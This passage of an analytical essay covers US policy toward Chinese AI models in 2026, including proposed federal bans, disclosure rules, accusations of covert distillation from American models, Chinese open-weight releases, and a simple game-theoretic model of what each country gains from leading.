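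Members of Congress want broader limits. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on October 1, would ban most federal use of Chinese models and of software built on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill would keep the models of ten named Chinese developers out of the Pentagon, along with "derivative models" made from them by retraining, merging or distillation. That section would probably cover Composer 2, which the American coding company Cursor built on a version of Kimi. Neither proposal had become law by early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its own version of the defense bill by mid-October, when the Senate's was still a committee text.

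In November, officials from the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Reuters' sources described it as a way to discourage use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. AsiaOne reports that officials had not taken punitive action against Chinese AI companies by then.

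This restraint is weak evidence that officials think the prize has shrunk, because China can retaliate. According to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, the White House held back to avoid escalating tensions. China could have responded by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals, which American technology companies need.

### Distillation as free-riding

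The administration's main public complaint about K3 was that Moonshot had copied an American closed model. In April, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July he said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while avoiding detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones.

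A laboratory that distills another model, by training on its answers, is free-riding in the economic sense because it avoids part of the cost of working out how to produce them. People who download open models also benefit without paying, and the administration encourages that, so officials objected to deception rather than to copying itself. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios says that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation and condemns only large, covert campaigns to take American technology. Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for the same kind of conduct.

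Fedasiuk thinks this is the right distinction, partly because a ban on distillation would be impossible to enforce. Every laboratory uses the technique, and any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. The covert campaigns are also hard to detect. Chan, in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, compares finding them to looking for needles in an enormous haystack.

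Anthropic has tried to detect distillers anyway. In October it said new defenses had cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent, and that its detection system had a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. Even a rate that low could affect many honest customers. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a distiller and the system wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000, it would flag about ten honest accounts for every distiller's account. Zhou reports that Sacks suggested such defenses make government action less urgent.

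How much Moonshot gained from Fable is uncertain. Anthropic kept Fable offline from June 12 to July 1 because of the Commerce Department's order, so Moonshot had little time to collect Fable's answers before releasing K3 on July 16. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in its training method and says Moonshot developed its own way of coordinating groups of agents. He expects that stopping distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Even so, distillation makes open release more damaging to the United States, because a Chinese laboratory that trains a model on a closed American model's answers and releases it openly gives everyone some of the closed model's ability.

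### Beijing and the strongest Chinese models

Chinese officials have encouraged open release in general terms, and there is no public sign that they have blocked a company from publishing a model because it was too capable. Zhipu and Moonshot both published models in the summer of 2026 that were among the strongest in China. By late July, Xi had publicly called for "openness" in AI development, according to the newspaper that published Chow's article. When Reuters asked about the American disclosure plan, the Chinese Embassy in Washington said that politicizing technology would hold back AI everywhere and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights.

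The House committees go further and call open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They point to the State Council's wish for an open-source ecosystem with international influence, and to the state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power that help Chinese developers survive heavy losses. They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Their wording is much blunter than anything in the AI Plus opinions, but the researchers don't set policy. The subsidies show that Beijing wants a strong AI industry, but officials might pay them even if every company kept its weights private. The committees also have an incentive to describe open release as a state plan rather than a collection of company decisions, because a plan makes a better case for legislation.

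However, the committees also write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, though they don't say it has adopted such a limit. A restriction would be hard to combine with open release, since people overseas can download published weights as easily as people in China. Companies would have to keep their best models closed, or publish them only after newer ones had replaced them.

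In mid-November, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. The company says the model rivals those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Keeping it closed looks more like a business decision than government policy. If officials had ordered Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models, Zhipu would probably not have released the weights of such a capable model in September. Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. The company runs a large cloud business, and customers who can't download its best model have to pay to use it on Alibaba's cloud.

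Other Chinese companies will face the same pressure. Zhipu had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but by July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion, about 600 times as much. It can't justify that valuation by giving everything away. The House committees report that new licenses for Chinese open models already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Alibaba may have received a private instruction, but its own interests are enough to explain Qwen4-Max.

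### The contest over each part of the prize

In the contest model, open models reduce effort only where they give the loser what the winner has, and they can also create something new to compete for. Let $t$ be the number of months before an open model matches the leader's best closed one, $e$ the value of each month of exclusive use, and $U$ the value of having the world's users on one's own models. The gap between winning and losing is then

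$$V = et + U.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $e$ is 5 and $t$ falls from 8 months to 4. Exclusive use is then worth 20 instead of 40. Better open models also attract more users, so suppose that $U$ rises from 10 to 40. $V$ then grows from 50 to 60, and each country's effort rises from 12.5 to 15 even though the lead is worth half as much.

The US government has begun to count model downloads and discuss naming companies that use Qwen. Members of Congress have said openly that they fear dependence on Chinese models. Some of this conduct suggests that the administration values users for their own sake. That inference is fairly safe, because Chinese models save American companies money and a government interested only in AI adoption would welcome them.

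Free models should shrink the prize most in domestic adoption, and so far Washington has let private companies use whichever models they like. No official has said that it no longer matters which country leads in adoption. The administration may have left companies alone only because it dislikes regulation or fears Beijing's response.

For military advantage, the model predicts more competition over resources that open weights don't provide, especially computing power. The November rule on rented chips fits this prediction. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule requires foreign data centers serving Chinese companies to identify their end users, and that it took effect on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. The official reason was to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls,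 and the link with open models is an inference. Still, the administration probably wouldn't have risked annoying Xi that day if it thought open weights had made the military contest pointless.

The threats of sanctions over Fable suggest that officials still value having exclusive use of the best models, if only for a few months. They may believe that general AI is near, so that even a short lead might be decisive, or they may want to protect Anthropic's sales. They mostly spoke of theft, which fits either motive.

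China's position is different because it is behind at the frontier but ahead in open models. By publishing its models, it gives up few months of exclusive use and can gain many users. If the model is right, Beijing will encourage open release while Chinese AI models are behind and become less willing as they catch up. The reported discussion of limits on overseas access fits this prediction because it came when the gap had narrowed, but a single unconfirmed report is weak evidence.
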